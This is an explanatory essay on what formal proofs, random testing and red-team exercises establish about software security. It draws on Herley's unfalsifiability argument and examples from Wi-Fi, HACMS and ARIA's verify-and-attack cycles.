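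Oded Goldreich, a theoretical computer scientist, replied to an earlier version of the article in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), accusing it of misconceptions about theoretical research. A practical reply is that each objection points to something a user can check. A careful reader can work out how much the conversion weakens the guarantee, and a computer can check every step of a proof, as it does for seL4. A computer check would probably have exposed the gap that Shoup found by hand.

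Checking a proof by computer doesn't remove the objection about assumptions. The Wi-Fi proof would have passed any checker, and the attack would still have worked. But proofs do limit where an attacker can succeed. Researchers found no such faults in the verified parts of IronFleet, Verdi, Chapar, CompCert and lean-zip, despite months of manual work or large numbers of automated tests. Attackers had to look elsewhere, so defenders can concentrate on the remaining code and assumptions.

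### What does a failed attack establish?

A trial can show that a system is insecure, but not that it is secure. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research makes this point about all observations in *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016). If nobody breaks in, the system may be secure, or the attackers may have lacked time, skill or interest.

Herley is mainly concerned with claims that a particular precaution is necessary. If an expert says a plant must change its passwords every month, and the plant ignores this for ten years without a break-in, the expert can say it was lucky. Precautions accumulate because a new attack can always justify adding one, but no experience can justify dropping one.

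A formal model partly avoids Herley's objection, because a claim of necessity can be proved false within the model. In the network of five computers, the defender could keep to the safety rule forever whether or not anyone removed the forgotten link. Removing the link was therefore provably unnecessary for that rule, although it kept many more computers clean. The owner still has to justify the model, and Herley's objection applies fully to that justification.

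Herley's argument also explains why surviving a red team is less informative than surviving random trials. If a component fails independently with the same probability on each demand and survives n random demands, an engineer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. This limit remains valid as long as those conditions hold.

The same formula would give a limit of about one in 35 million for the 106 million tests of lean-zip, but those files weren't a random sample, because the testing program chose them to reach unusual parts of the code. An attacker doesn't choose at random either, and if one file in a trillion causes a fault and he can work out which, he will send that file every time.

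A red team usually finds more security faults than random testing does, because its members think about the design. When it finds none, it's hard to quantify how secure the system is. The team's attempts aren't independent, since people who share training and tools tend to miss the same things. Future attackers may also be better equipped, and they don't have to follow the test's rules.

Suppose an owner thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has a serious flaw, and that the red team would find such a flaw 40% of the time. If the team finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls only to

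(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 37.5%.

If the team would find a flaw 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 9%. The value of the test therefore depends on a detection rate that the owner doesn't know. Hiring a second team helps much less if it tends to miss the same flaws as the first.

Owners can estimate the share of flaws a test team finds by secretly planting known flaws and counting how many the team catches. HACMS ran a similar check by letting its testers attack the original vehicles, and their success showed that they were competent. Both methods probably overestimate the share, because flaws that remain after careful verification are likely to be harder to find than flaws in an unprotected drone or flaws the designers thought to plant.

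### Attack, repair and prove again

A successful attack on a verified system shows that something in its assurance was wrong or missing. The repair depends on what that was:

- If the attack went through unverified code, the builders can fix the code and extend the proof to cover it.
- If the software met its specification and still did harm, they have to change the specification.
- If the attacker did something that the threat model excluded, they have to add that move and search for a defence again.
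- If the proof tools had a fault, they have to update the tools and recheck every proof, which usually takes only computer time.

In the truck example, the builders would measure the brakes on wet ground with a full load, put the worst result into the model, and prove the controller safe again. The new proof would cover every speed and distance, whereas an ordinary patch might fix only the situation the testers had used. The proof would also show whether the repair had broken anything else that the specification covers.

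Manufacturers began to correct their Wi-Fi devices in 2017, and people relied on those repairs for three years before Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger published the first formal argument that the corrected protocol meets its security goals. They used Tamarin, which was also used to check WireGuard, with a model detailed enough to reproduce the 2017 attacks.

The Lean developers were much faster, merging a repair for the memory-safety part of the September 2026 flaw about three hours after receiving the report and resolving the remaining disagreement within five days. The repair protected users only after they installed the new version, and anyone who had accepted outside proofs with the old version had reason to check them again.

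HACMS built this kind of repetition into its schedule of three 18-month phases. Cofer (2018) describes the testers as "friendly adversaries" whose findings the builders used in the next round of development.

ARIA's programme shortens the cycle to eight weeks. Building teams spend six weeks writing and verifying a component against a stated specification and threat model. An independent red team then attacks it for one week, and in the last week the builders study the red team's report and choose their next target. ARIA won't let one organisation both build and attack. The red team can watch the building work throughout, so it has six weeks to prepare.

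Its report must describe each attempted attack and include enough material for others to reproduce any that succeed. Teams must also publish their specifications and proofs so that outsiders can look for false assumptions. The first cycle was due to start on 1 September 2026, which puts the first week of attacks in mid-October, so no results were due by early October.

A week is short, especially since the same red team may have to examine three to five components at once. As a share of build time, though, it is about twice what the HACMS testers had for the first rebuilt drone. A greater weakness is that the builders choose a new target after each cycle. ARIA allows later targets to build on earlier ones, but if a team moves to something unrelated, its first component may never be attacked again within the programme. By contrast, the HACMS testers returned to the same vehicles in successive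 phases.

Once a component is in use, real attackers can search for flaws every week. Suppose they and the red team would each need an average of ten weeks of searching to find a particular flaw, but the red team searches only one week in eight. The red team would then find the flaw first only about one time in nine, because the attackers search eight times as often. If AI tools let the red team search continuously, its chance rises to one in two. The owner also needs a way to hear about flaws that outsiders find, and a simpler backup to run while the builders repair the component and prove it again.
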